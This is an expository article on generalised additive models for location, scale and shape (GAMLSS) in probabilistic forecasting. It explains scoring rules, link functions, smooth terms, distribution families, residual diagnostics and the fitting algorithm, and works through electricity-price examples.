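# Generalised additive models for location, scale and shape in probabilistic forecasting, and how their interpretability compares with black-box methods

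## What is a probabilistic forecast, and how is one judged?

Generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS) are regression models that forecast a probability distribution for an uncertain quantity, such as a price, a wind speed or a child's height. The statisticians Robert Rigby and Mikis Stasinopoulos proposed them in 2005, and the World Health Organization used them to build its child growth standards. An ordinary regression predicts one number, usually an average. A GAMLSS also predicts how far the outcome may stray from that average and on which side, with a separate equation for each property. Neural networks and boosted decision trees can also predict distributions, and can pick up patterns that a sum of simple effects leaves out. People call them black boxes because nobody can follow how they turn inputs into a forecast by reading the fitted model. The choice between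 the two depends on how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using readable equations, and that depends on what counts as an accurate distribution.

### One price, four forecasts

Most of the direct comparisons come from electricity markets, so an electricity price is a convenient example. In a day-ahead auction, traders submit buy and sell orders for each hour of the following day, and the price for each hour is set where the supply and demand curves cross. In Britain they must submit their orders by 09:20 the day before, without knowing how hard the wind will blow or which power stations will break down. Prices are usually moderate but occasionally extreme. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the median British price in 2025 was about £81 per megawatt-hour, while prices fell below zero in 149 hours, exceeded £200 in 52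 hours and peaked at £620.

Suppose a forecaster is predicting the price at six o'clock tomorrow evening. A point forecast is a single number, say £80. A prediction interval is a range with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that the price will fall between £60 and £100. The forecaster can also give a set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the price that has a 90% chance of not being exceeded, here £100. The 0.1 quantile is £60, and the 0.5 quantile, or median, is £80. An interval is therefore a pair of quantiles, and adding more quantiles makes the forecast more detailed. Agrawal and O'Sullivan use eleven, while Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026), in *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, use 99, one for each percentile.

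A full distribution covers every possible outcome. Statisticians usually write it as a cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(z)$ is the probability that the price is at most $z$. A normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of £80 and a standard deviation of £15.60 matches all the numbers above. It also gives probabilities that no one specified in advance, such as the chance of a price above £120, which is about one in 200.

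Under the same bell curve, the chance of a price above £200 is less than one in a hundred trillion. Forecasts for those 52 expensive hours would presumably have been centred above £80, but a bell curve still looks like a poor choice for this market because its shape is fixed. Location is where a distribution lies, and scale is how wide it is. Skewness is the degree to which one side stretches further than the other. Tail weight is how much probability sits far from the centre, compared with a bell curve of similar width. Only the location and scale of a bell curve, or normal distribution, can be adjusted, so it is always symmetrical and its tails are always thin.

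### Calibration and sharpness

A predicted distribution is harder to score than a single predicted number because it covers a range of possible outcomes, only one of which happens. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set out the principle that the field has largely adopted, which is that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distribution is.

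Sharpness depends only on the forecast, not on the outcome, so a forecaster can make a forecast as sharp as they like. The forecaster above could narrow the interval to £70–£90, still call it an 80% interval, and appear twice as well informed. If the bell curve was right, the price would fall inside the narrower interval only 48% of the time. A trader who had set money aside for a miss one day in five would face one roughly every other day. In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) describe a model designed for sharpness without regard to calibration as little more than a point forecast presented as a probabilistic one.

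A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows that calibration is not enough by itself either. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and states the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and states the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. The unfocused forecaster knows $\mu$ but blends the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after the researcher who thought of the example, picks one of three students at random to make each forecast. One student's distribution is centred too high, another's is centred too low, and the third's is too wide.

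| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage does not distinguish the four forecasters. A finer check is to plot a histogram of the probability integral transform, which is the value $F(y)$ for each outcome $y$. The histogram should be flat. A U shape usually means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means bias. All four histograms look flat, so this check does not distinguish the forecasters either. Only the widths and the two scores in the last columns (lower is better for both) identify the best-informed forecaster.

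A forecast can also do well on average but fail in the hours that matter most. Agrawal and O'Sullivan tested a 90% interval built on LEAR (LASSO-estimated autoregression), a linear model with many inputs and a common electricity benchmark. Over 2025 the interval covered 89.3% of all hours, closer to the target than with any other model they tried, but only 6% of the hours above £200, or about three of 52. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster misses more often in hours picked out afterwards for their extreme prices. Judging by those hours alone would also favour a forecaster who predicted a spike every day. Still, a combination of three models covered 65% of the same hours and scored better than LEAR over the whole year, so most of the shortfall was avoidable.

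### Turning a forecast into a score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and a good one rewards both calibration and sharpness. It must be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. Some plausible rules are not proper. One example penalises both error and vagueness by adding the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that under this rule a forecaster can always improve the expected score by claiming to have no uncertainty.

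For a single quantile, the proper score in common use is the pinball loss. If $q$ is the forecast of the quantile at level $\tau$ and $y$ is the outcome, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

If the 0.9 quantile forecast is £100, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 when the price turns out to be £120 and 0.1 × 20 = 2 when it is £80. Both forecasts miss by £20, but the loss is larger when the price is above the forecast. This asymmetry makes the expected loss smallest when the forecast $q$ is the true $\tau$ quantile. Raising $q$ by a pound adds $1-\tau$ to the loss when the price is below $q$ and subtracts $\tau$ when the price is above it. These effects balance on average when the probability of a price below $q$ is $\tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. At the median, the loss is half the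 absolute error.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same job for the whole distribution. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, call it the most widely used proper score. Its definition is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2 \, dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score thus measures the gap between the forecast curve and the step that a forecaster with perfect foresight would have drawn. It comes in the same unit as the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so the two kinds of forecast can compete on one scale. Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula for the normal distribution. By that formula, the bell curve around £80 scores about £3.60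 if the price is exactly £80, and about £31 if the price is £120. A bare point forecast of £80 would score £0 and £40. Admitting uncertainty costs a little on good days and saves more on bad ones.

CRPS is also twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, which gives a practical shortcut for anyone holding 99 percentiles:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) \approx \frac{2}{99} \sum_{k=1}^{99} \rho_{k/100}(y, q_{k/100}).$$

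Chęć and colleagues report the average pinball loss without the factor of two, so their numbers are about half the CRPS. Agrawal and O'Sullivan include the factor, but their eleven quantile levels run only from 0.05 to 0.95, so their score omits the outermost tails.

The log score looks only at the density $f$, the height of the predicted curve, at the outcome that occurred:

$$\text{LogS}(f, y) = -\log f(y).$$

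The log score penalises large misses more heavily than CRPS does. When the forecast is a normal distribution, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the distance, whereas CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it, so a handful of price spikes can dominate an average log score. An advantage of the log score is that minimising it over past data is the same as fitting a model by maximum likelihood. But it requires a density, which a list of quantiles does not provide, so comparisons between very different methods tend to rely on CRPS or pinball loss.

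Training a model on a proper score does not guarantee calibrated forecasts. A score is proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score, but a particular model fitted to last year's prices may not find that distribution. Calibration therefore needs its own check, whatever the training objective. Lettner and colleagues trained two kinds of neural forecaster on hourly European electricity prices, and both came out biased or overconfident. They blame the scores for favouring sharpness, but their own results make that hard to accept in full. When they replaced pinball loss with an objective that targets calibration directly, CRPS rose from 16.87 to 21.74 and the calibration error more than doubled. They changed part of the model at the same time, so the comparison is not a clean one.

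Small differences in score may also be due to chance. The Diebold-Mariano test is used to check whether the average daily difference between two models' losses is further from zero than chance would explain, allowing for similarity between neighbouring days. In Agrawal and O'Sullivan's full year of British prices, a 4.4% gap in CRPS between a neural network and a forest of decision trees was not statistically significant on this test.

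### Where the distribution comes from

Several established methods produce a forecast distribution. Historical simulation adds the quantiles of past errors to a point forecast, so if the price has exceeded the forecast by £20 or more one time in ten, the 0.9 quantile is the forecast plus £20. Conformal prediction, in its basic form, uses the absolute size of past errors to put a symmetrical interval around the point forecast, with coverage guaranteed on average as long as future errors behave like past ones. Quantile regression fits a separate equation for each quantile by minimising pinball loss. GARCH, a model from finance, calculates each day's variance from the previous day's squared error and variance. Distributional regression chooses a family of distributions and predicts its parameters from covariates, the input variables known when the forecast is made. GAMLSS and neural networks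 that output these parameters are both forms of distributional regression.

These approaches differ in what can widen a forecast. Historical simulation, basic conformal prediction and GARCH use past errors. Quantile regression and distributional regression can respond to the conditions expected tomorrow, which seems to matter a great deal for electricity prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan compared British prices in 2023 and 2024 with residual load, which is forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar power. Negative prices occurred only when residual load was below 5 gigawatts. At 30 gigawatts or more, 40% of prices were above £150. When they applied conformal prediction to their neural network's intervals, average coverage returned to its target, but coverage of hours with prices above £200 rose only from 12% to 19%, because every hour received the same adjustment.

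Quantile regression fits a separate equation for each quantile, so the predicted 0.8 quantile can end up above the 0.9 quantile. This is impossible for a real distribution, and forecasters have to sort the results or constrain the fit. A model that predicts a distribution's parameters never has this problem, but it can fit poorly if the chosen family of distributions is wrong. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025) note in *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* that such methods give interpretable forecasts, but the reliability of their intervals depends on the assumed distribution.

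### From linear regression to GAMLSS

GAMLSS builds on two earlier extensions of linear regression. Linear regression models the average outcome as a weighted sum of covariates and assumes normal errors with constant variance. In 1972 John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced generalised linear models, which allow other distributions, such as the Poisson for counts, and use a link function to relate the average to the weighted sum. In 1986 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models, which replace the straight-line effects with smooth curves estimated from the data. Both extensions focus on the average and use distributions from the exponential family, which offers little control over skewness and tails.

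Rigby and Stasinopoulos removed both restrictions in 2005 with a framework that works with almost any parametric distribution and has a separate equation for each of its parameters: location, scale and up to two for shape. The effects in each equation can be linear or smooth. Serinaldi applied the framework to electricity prices in 2011, but fifteen years later Chęć and colleagues still describe its use in short-term price forecasting as limited.

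## How does GAMLSS turn covariates into a whole distribution?

The smallest GAMLSS worth using is a normal distribution with two equations, one for its mean and one for its standard deviation. Suppose that in an invented market the only covariate is residual load $r$, which is demand minus wind and solar power, in gigawatts. The price, in pounds per megawatt-hour, is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where

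$$\mu = 10 + 1.5r, \qquad \log \sigma = 1.6 + 0.02r.$$

On a windy night with $r = 20$, the mean is 10 + 30 = £40. The log standard deviation is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2, so the standard deviation is $e^2$, or about £7.40. The 95% quantile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so here it is £52. On a still winter evening with $r = 50$, the mean is £85, the standard deviation is $e^{2.6}$, or about £13.50, and the 95% quantile is £107. The mean and standard deviation determine the whole normal distribution, so we can also use them to calculate the probability of any price range. For example, the chance of a price above £100 is about 13% on the still evening and almost zero on the windy night.

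An ordinary regression uses one standard deviation for all hours, which would be about £10.90 if the data contained equal numbers of these nights and evenings. Its 95% quantile would then be too high at night and too low in the evening. Prices would exceed it on roughly one night in 130 and one evening in eleven, instead of the stated one in twenty. Averaged over all hours, the rate would still be close to 5%.

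### The general equations

Rigby and Stasinopoulos (2005), in *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*, set out the general model. With four parameters, the model for an outcome $y$ is

$$y \sim \mathcal{D}(\mu, \sigma, \nu, \tau),$$

$$g_1(\mu) = \eta_1, \quad g_2(\sigma) = \eta_2, \quad g_3(\nu) = \eta_3, \quad g_4(\tau) = \eta_4,$$

$$\eta_k = \beta_{k0} + \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, x_j + \sum_j f_{kj}(x_j).$$

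Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the family of distributions, such as the normal, which the analyst picks in advance. The location is $\mu$, the scale is $\sigma$, and $\nu$ and $\tau$ control the shape. (This $\tau$ is not the quantile level in the pinball loss.) Each predictor $\eta_k$ is a sum of covariate effects. Some effects are linear, with a coefficient $\beta_{kj}$ multiplying the covariate, and others are smooth curves $f_{kj}$. The link function $g_k$ connects each parameter to its predictor.

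To make a forecast, a forecaster puts tomorrow's covariates into the equations, adds up the terms in each predictor, inverts each link function to get the parameters, and calculates quantiles or probabilities from the resulting distribution. In the example above, $g_1$ leaves the mean unchanged, $g_2$ is the logarithm, and the normal distribution has no $\nu$ or $\tau$.

The equations need not contain the same covariates. Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007), in *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R*, remark that an analyst will seldom need covariates in all of them. Gilbert, Browell and Stephen (2022), in *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network*, model electricity demand at substations. Their equation for the location includes demand a day and a week earlier, the previous day's peak, the type of day and the season. They limited the equation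 for the scale to the time of day for robustness. Their household model also has two shape parameters, both constant.

### Link functions

A predictor can take any value, but a standard deviation has to be positive, so a link function connects the two. The link also determines how covariate effects combine. Choosing one is therefore a modelling decision as well as a technical convenience, as *Distributional Regression Models*, a textbook chapter by the developers of GAMLSS, points out.

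The identity link sets the parameter equal to the predictor. It is the usual choice for the location of a variable that can be negative, such as a price. Effects add up in the parameter's own units, so each extra gigawatt of residual load raises the mean price by £1.50, regardless of the values of the other covariates.

With a log link, the parameter is $e^{\eta}$, so it is always positive and effects multiply. Each extra gigawatt of residual load multiplies the standard deviation by $e^{0.02}$, an increase of about 2%. If public holidays added 0.3 to the same predictor, they would multiply the standard deviation by 1.35, raising it from £7.40 to £10 at 20 gigawatts and from £13.50 to £18.20 at 50. An identity link could match the original standard deviations at 20 and 50 gigawatts with a straight line, but the line would be negative for residual loads below about −16.5 gigawatts, which can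 occur when wind and solar power far exceed demand.

The log link can produce extreme values because exponentials grow fast. If a typing error turned a residual load of 50 into 500, the standard deviation in the example would be about £109,000. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, warns about such extreme values and suggests a link called logident, which is logarithmic for parameters up to 1 and linear above 1. The softplus function, common in neural networks, has a similar effect without joining two pieces. It sets the parameter to $\log(1 + e^{\eta})$, which stays positive, behaves like $e^{\eta}$ when the predictor is very negative, and nearly equals the predictor when the predictor is large.

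| Predictor | Parameter with log link | With softplus | With logident |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 148 | 5.01 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 10.00 | 11.00 |

Softplus is safer, but its coefficients are harder to interpret. Effects roughly multiply when the parameter is small and roughly add when it is large, so no single percentage describes a coefficient.

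### Smooth terms

A straight line is often too simple for the effect of a covariate. A smooth term lets the data determine the curve. It is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions $B_1, \dots, B_K$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k B_k(x).$$

A common choice is the B-spline basis, in which each function is a small hump covering a short stretch of the covariate's range and equal to zero elsewhere. Neighbouring humps overlap. Raising the weight $b_k$ lifts the curve around the $k$th hump and leaves distant parts unchanged. Because the basis functions are fixed, estimating a curve means estimating its weights, much like the coefficients of a linear regression.

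With many humps and no further restriction, the curve would chase every random bump in the data. Penalised splines, or P-splines, therefore combine a generous number of humps with a roughness penalty, which in its usual form is

$$\lambda \sum_{k=3}^{K} (b_k - 2b_{k-1} + b_{k-2})^2.$$

The term in brackets measures how sharply the weights bend. For the weights 1, 2, 3 it is zero, because they lie on a straight line. For 1, 3, 2 it is −3, so its square adds 9 to the sum. Fitting the model balances this penalty against how closely the curve matches the data. If $\lambda$ is zero, the penalty has no effect and the curve can wiggle freely. As $\lambda$ grows, the curve approaches a straight line. Statisticians measure the curve's flexibility by its effective degrees of freedom, roughly the equivalent number of free coefficients. A straight line has two, its slope and its constant.

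Stasinopoulos and Rigby show how polynomials, an older way to draw curves, can go wrong. They modelled counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, against age in 609 uninfected children born to mothers with HIV. They tried polynomials up to degree eight, and two standard selection criteria favoured degree seven. But that curve wobbled implausibly at the oldest ages, where it followed the data too closely. Every coefficient of a polynomial affects the whole curve, whereas each B-spline weight affects only part of it.

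Some distribution parameters can support more flexible curves than others. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) forecast British electricity demand net of small-scale generation. They modelled the effects of temperature and time of day on average demand using curves with up to 35 basis functions each. For the extreme tails, where data are scarce, they used a separate GAMLSS with a log link on the scale, linear effects of wind speed and sunshine, a single curve with four basis functions, and a constant shape parameter.

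### Families for prices, demand and sales

GAMLSS offers more than 100 distributions, according to its developers' website, *Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale and Shape*. The range of possible outcomes rules out many of them. For example, electricity prices can be negative, which excludes the gamma and log-normal distributions. Household electricity demand in Gilbert and colleagues' data could not be negative and was skewed to the right, so they used the generalised beta prime, a distribution on the positive numbers. They found the normal distribution adequate for substations, which combine the demand of many households.

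For outcomes on the whole real line, four families cover most needs. The normal distribution suits quantities that vary symmetrically with few surprises.

Student's t distribution adds a parameter for the tails, the degrees of freedom $\nu$. The normal density falls off like $e^{-z^2/2}$, where $z$ is the distance from the centre in units of $\sigma$, while the t density falls off like a power, $(1 + z^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$. Small values of $\nu$ put far more probability in both tails than the normal does, and the t distribution approaches the normal as $\nu$ grows. The t distribution suits data with occasional large deviations in both directions, such as daily returns on shares.

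Johnson's SU distribution has four parameters and allows for skewness as well. One way to understand it is to start with a standard normal variable $Z$ and stretch it:

$$y = \mu + c\,\sigma\left[\sinh\!\left(\frac{Z + \nu}{\tau}\right) - m\right].$$

The hyperbolic sine, $\sinh(x) = (e^x - e^{-x})/2$, hardly changes small values but stretches large ones exponentially. The constants $m$ and $c$, which depend only on $\nu$ and $\tau$, make $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A positive $\nu$ gives a longer right tail and a negative $\nu$ a longer left tail. A small $\tau$ makes the tails heavy, and as $\tau$ grows the distribution approaches the normal. This flexibility suits electricity prices, which have spikes and may be skewed in either direction depending on the hour.

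The sinh-arcsinh distribution also has four parameters. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) applies a version of it to Spanish prices in which $\mu$ is the median, $\nu$ mainly affects the left tail and $\tau$ the right. Values of $\nu$ or $\tau$ below 1 make the corresponding tail heavier than a normal distribution's, and values above 1 make it lighter. If both equal 1, the distribution is normal. Johnson's SU cannot produce light tails, so the sinh-arcsinh is the more natural choice for data that might have them, or whose two tails behave differently.

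On the still evening from the example, with $r = 50$, replacing the normal distribution with a t with 4 degrees of freedom and the same scale parameter raises the 99% quantile from £116 to £135. The chance of a price above £200 rises from practically zero to about one in 2,000. Part of this increase comes from a larger standard deviation rather than from the shape, because the standard deviation of a t distribution is its scale parameter multiplied by $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-2)}$, or 1.41 when $\nu = 4$. If the t is rescaled to have the same standard deviation as the normal, its 99% quantile drops to £121 and its 95% quantile to £105, which is below the normal's £107. At equal standard deviations, the heavier-tailed distribution therefore makes extreme prices more likely and moderately high ones less likely.

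| Distribution at $r = 50$ | 1% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | £54 | £85 | £107 | £116 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom, same scale parameter | £35 | £85 | £114 | £135 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom, same standard deviation | £49 | £85 | £105 | £121 |
| Johnson's SU, $\nu = 1$, $\tau = 1.5$, same mean and standard deviation | £61 | £83 | £109 | £130 |
| Sinh-arcsinh, $\nu = 1$, $\tau = 0.8$, same median and scale parameter | £53 | £85 | £116 | £132 |

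If the upper end of the t distribution reaches £135, its lower end must reach £35. Johnson's SU is skewed, so it raises both ends together. The sinh-arcsinh distribution stretches the upper end and leaves the lower end almost where it is under the normal distribution.

Retail sales need a different kind of family, because a shop sells whole numbers of items and often none. The standard starting point is the Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter and a variance equal to its mean. Ziel examined sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten shops, using data from the M5 forecasting contest, and found that the variance exceeded the mean for almost all of them. The negative binomial distribution allows for this. Its most common form has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu + \sigma\mu^2$, so $\sigma$ controls the extra spread, and log links keep both parameters positive. If a product sells two units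 a day on average, the chance of selling none is 14% under a Poisson distribution. Under a negative binomial with $\sigma = 1$, the variance is 6 instead of 2 and that chance is 33%. In the M5 data, the negative binomial came much closer than the Poisson to the actual share of days without sales, but did not match it exactly.

### Choosing a family and checking it

Once several families are in the running, information criteria offer a quick way to rank them. Florencio, Cribari-Neto and Ospina (2011), in *Real estate appraisal of land lots using GAMLSS models*, give the general form:

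$$\text{GAIC} = -2 \log L + c \times \text{df},$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, df is its total effective degrees of freedom, and $c$ is the penalty for each one. The model with the lowest value wins. The Akaike criterion (AIC) uses $c = 2$. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) uses $c = \log n$ for $n$ observations, which favours simpler models, and the Hannan-Quinn criterion uses $2\log\log n$, which falls between the two in samples of any reasonable size.

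Stasinopoulos and Rigby used the AIC to compare distributions fitted to the number of head lice on 1,083 prisoners in India in the late 1930s. The Poisson distribution scored 29,175, the negative binomial 4,654, and the three-parameter Sichel distribution 4,646. The Poisson is worse than the others by more than 24,500 points, a gap that no plausible penalty would reverse. The Sichel improves on the negative binomial by only 7.5 points, or 2.5 under the BIC, so the case for the third parameter is much weaker.

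An information criterion ranks candidate distributions but cannot show that all of them fit badly. *Distributional Regression Models* gives an example using the body mass index of 7,294 Dutch boys and young men from infancy to 22. The developers fitted smooth curves for the average with normal, gamma and inverse Gaussian distributions. The inverse Gaussian had the lowest AIC, yet 4.2% of the boys were above its 97th centile and only 1.8% were below its 3rd, when both figures should have been 3%. A doctor who used those centiles to pick out children at risk would flag too many as overweight and too few as underweight. The four-parameter Box-Cox t distribution, with a smooth effect of age in the equation for each parameter, fitted well.

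Quantile residuals detect this kind of misfit. A quantile residual is the probability integral transform $F(y)$ converted to the scale of a standard normal variable:

$$\hat r = \Phi^{-1}\big(F(y)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For a normal forecast this is simply the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. The advantage over a histogram of $F(y)$ is that it spreads out the tails. Suppose the price at $r = 50$ turns out to be £135. Under the normal distribution $F(y)$ is 0.9999, and under the t with the same scale parameter it is 0.99. Both would land in the last bar of a histogram, but the residuals are 3.7 and 2.3. A few residuals of 2.3 in a year of hourly prices are to be expected, while several of 3.7 would be strong evidence against the normal. For counts, where $F$ jumps from one whole number to the next, analysts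 draw a random value within the jump so that the residuals are still normal when the model is right.

If the model is right, the residuals of any family look like draws from a standard normal distribution, so the same plots work for every family. A quantile-quantile plot sets the sorted residuals against the values expected from a standard normal sample, and the points should lie along a diagonal line. A worm plot shows only the vertical gaps between the points and that line, which makes small departures easier to see. The points form a string, or worm, that should lie flat between two curved confidence bands. A worm that sits too high or too low means the location is wrong, and a sloping worm means the scale is wrong. A U shape, either way up, suggests a problem with the skewness, and an S shape suggests a problem with the tails. Drawing a separate worm for each range of a covariate shows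 where the model fails. For example, a price model might have a flat worm when residual load is low and an S-shaped one when it is high, which would suggest adding residual load to the equation for $\tau$.

All these checks use the data the model was fitted to, and a family that describes the past well may still forecast badly. To test the forecasts themselves, the analyst fits each candidate on one period, forecasts a later one, and compares the out-of-sample CRPS or pinball loss. Ciarreta and colleagues compared normal, Johnson's SU and sinh-arcsinh models this way over three years of Spanish prices, refitting them on the previous two years of data. They dropped several other families because the fitting procedure did not converge, which is a common practical reason for a short list of candidates.

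The two approaches can disagree, as Ziel's results on the Walmart data show. He divided the products into 100 groups and fitted seven count distributions to each. On the Hannan-Quinn criterion, the Poisson was the best family in only 1% of the groups, against 35% for the negative binomial and 32% for the Waring, a heavier-tailed relative. When he used a single family for every product, the Poisson's average pinball loss was 8.1% lower than that of the contest's best benchmark. The negative binomial's was 8.4% lower and the Waring's 3.8% higher. The disagreement may arise partly because likelihood penalises a badly underestimated tail much more severely than pinball loss does. The criterion was still useful for choosing a family for each group, since picking the one with the lowest value gave an overall improvement of 10.5%, more than any single family achieved.

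### What the model takes for granted

GAMLSS assumes that every observation follows the same family of distributions and that only the parameters change. If prices were normally distributed on quiet nights but had two peaks on tense evenings, one for each possible outcome of a power station failure, neither a normal nor a Johnson's SU distribution could describe both. Flexible families make this assumption less restrictive but don't remove it. In *Distribution-Free Location-Scale Regression*, Siegfried, Kook and Hothorn (2022) developed a close relative of GAMLSS that does remove it. They estimate the basic shape of the distribution from the data and let covariates act through only two predictors, one for location and one for scale. The analyst no longer has to choose a family, but loses the separate equations for skewness and tails.

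Effects must also add up on the scale of the predictor. In a model with residual load and the price of gas, an extra gigawatt of load would raise the mean electricity price by the same amount whether gas was cheap or expensive. That is doubtful, because a gas-fired station would probably supply the extra power. The analyst can add a joint term for the two covariates, but must think to include it. *First Steps*, a guide to the GAMLSS software gamlss2, includes such a term in a model of daily maximum temperatures at Munich airport. The model has a curve for the year, a curve for the day of the year, and a joint surface that lets the seasonal pattern change over the decades.

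Finally, the observations should be independent once the covariates are known. A breakdown at a power station that raises the price at five o'clock will probably raise it at six as well, and unless a covariate carries that information, both forecasts will miss in the same direction. Each hour's distribution can still be correct, but combining the hours as if they were independent can understate the uncertainty. If 24 hourly prices each have a standard deviation of £13.50 and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about £2.76. If they all move together, it is £13.50. Checks of the family's shape may not reveal this dependence. *Treatment effects beyond the mean using GAMLSS* (2018) models consumption in villages with a family whose quantile residuals looked satisfactory, yet the village alone explained about 10% of the variation in those residuals.

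The equations also depend on one another. The scale describes how far outcomes fall from the predicted location, so any error in the location also affects the estimated scale. If the true standard deviation is £7.40 but the predicted mean is £10 too low in half of the hours and £10 too high in the other half, the standard deviation will appear to be about £12.40. Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel (2024), in *Online Distributional Regression*, argue that the scale cannot be estimated correctly when the location equation is wrong, whereas a poor scale equation does less damage to the location estimate. They add that the problem can be worse for skewness and tails. An analyst who finds a strange effect in a shape equation should therefore check the location equation first.

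## How is the model fitted, and how does the LASSO select covariates?

Fitting a GAMLSS means finding the coefficients, in all its equations together, that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. In the normal model of the invented electricity market, hour $i$ contributes this amount to the log-likelihood:

$$\ell_i = -\log \sigma_i - \frac{(y_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \text{constant},$$

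where $y_i$ is the price, $\mu_i$ the predicted mean and $\sigma_i$ the predicted standard deviation.

The equations for the mean and the standard deviation depend on each other, so no formula gives the best coefficients in one step. Fitting the mean well means giving less weight to hours with erratic prices, and identifying those hours requires the standard deviations. But standard deviations measure distance from the mean. Rigby and Stasinopoulos therefore improve one equation at a time while holding the others fixed.

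### The Rigby-Stasinopoulos algorithm

The algorithm turns a difficult likelihood problem into a series of ordinary weighted regressions:

1. Start with rough values, such as the same mean and standard deviation for every hour.
2. Take the location equation. For each observation, calculate a working response and a weight from the derivatives of the log-likelihood.
3. Regress the working responses on the covariates, using the weights. This gives new coefficients and new predictors. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle.
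4. Do the same for the scale equation, then for each shape equation.
5. Go back to the location equation and repeat the whole cycle until the log-likelihood barely changes.

For a predictor $\eta$, the formulas are

$$u = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \eta}, \qquad w = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial \eta^2}\right], \qquad z = \eta + \frac{u}{w}.$$

The derivative $u$ shows which way to move the predictor to make the outcome more probable. The weight $w$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, and dividing $u$ by $w$ gives a step of sensible length. The working response $z$ is therefore the value the predictor would move to if it were adjusted for this observation alone. The regression finds the coefficients that fit the working responses of all the observations as closely as possible.

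For the mean of a normal distribution, $u = (y-\mu)/\sigma^2$ and $w = 1/\sigma^2$, so $z = \mu + (y - \mu) = y$. The working response is the price itself, and only the weight is new. In the invented market, the standard deviation is £7.40 on the windy night and £13.50 on the still evening, so a night price has about 3.3 times the weight of an evening one.

The standard deviation has a log link, so $\eta = \log\sigma$ and

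$$\ell = -\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 e^{-2\eta} + \text{constant}.$$

Differentiating once gives $u = (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2 - 1$. Differentiating again gives $-2(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, which is $-2$ on average because the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$. The weight is therefore 2 for every observation, and the working response is

$$z = \log \sigma + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

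Suppose the price on the still evening turns out to be £110, when the model predicted a mean of £85 and a standard deviation of £13.50. The error is 1.85 standard deviations, which squares to 3.43. The current predictor is 2.6, so the working response is 2.6 + (3.43 − 1)/2 = 3.8, and this observation pulls the predictor upwards. If the price had been exactly £85, the working response would have been 2.1, pulling the predictor slightly downwards. The working response can never be more than 0.5 below the current predictor, but it can be any amount above it if the error is large enough.

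Fitting a model to four prices, £60, £80, £90 and £110, shows how the repetition works. The mean is £85. With no covariates and equal weights, the regression for the scale is the average of the four working responses. Starting from a standard deviation of £10, the first step overshoots to £30.80, and later steps bring the estimate down to £22.20, £18.70, £18.05 and finally £18.03, where it stops changing.

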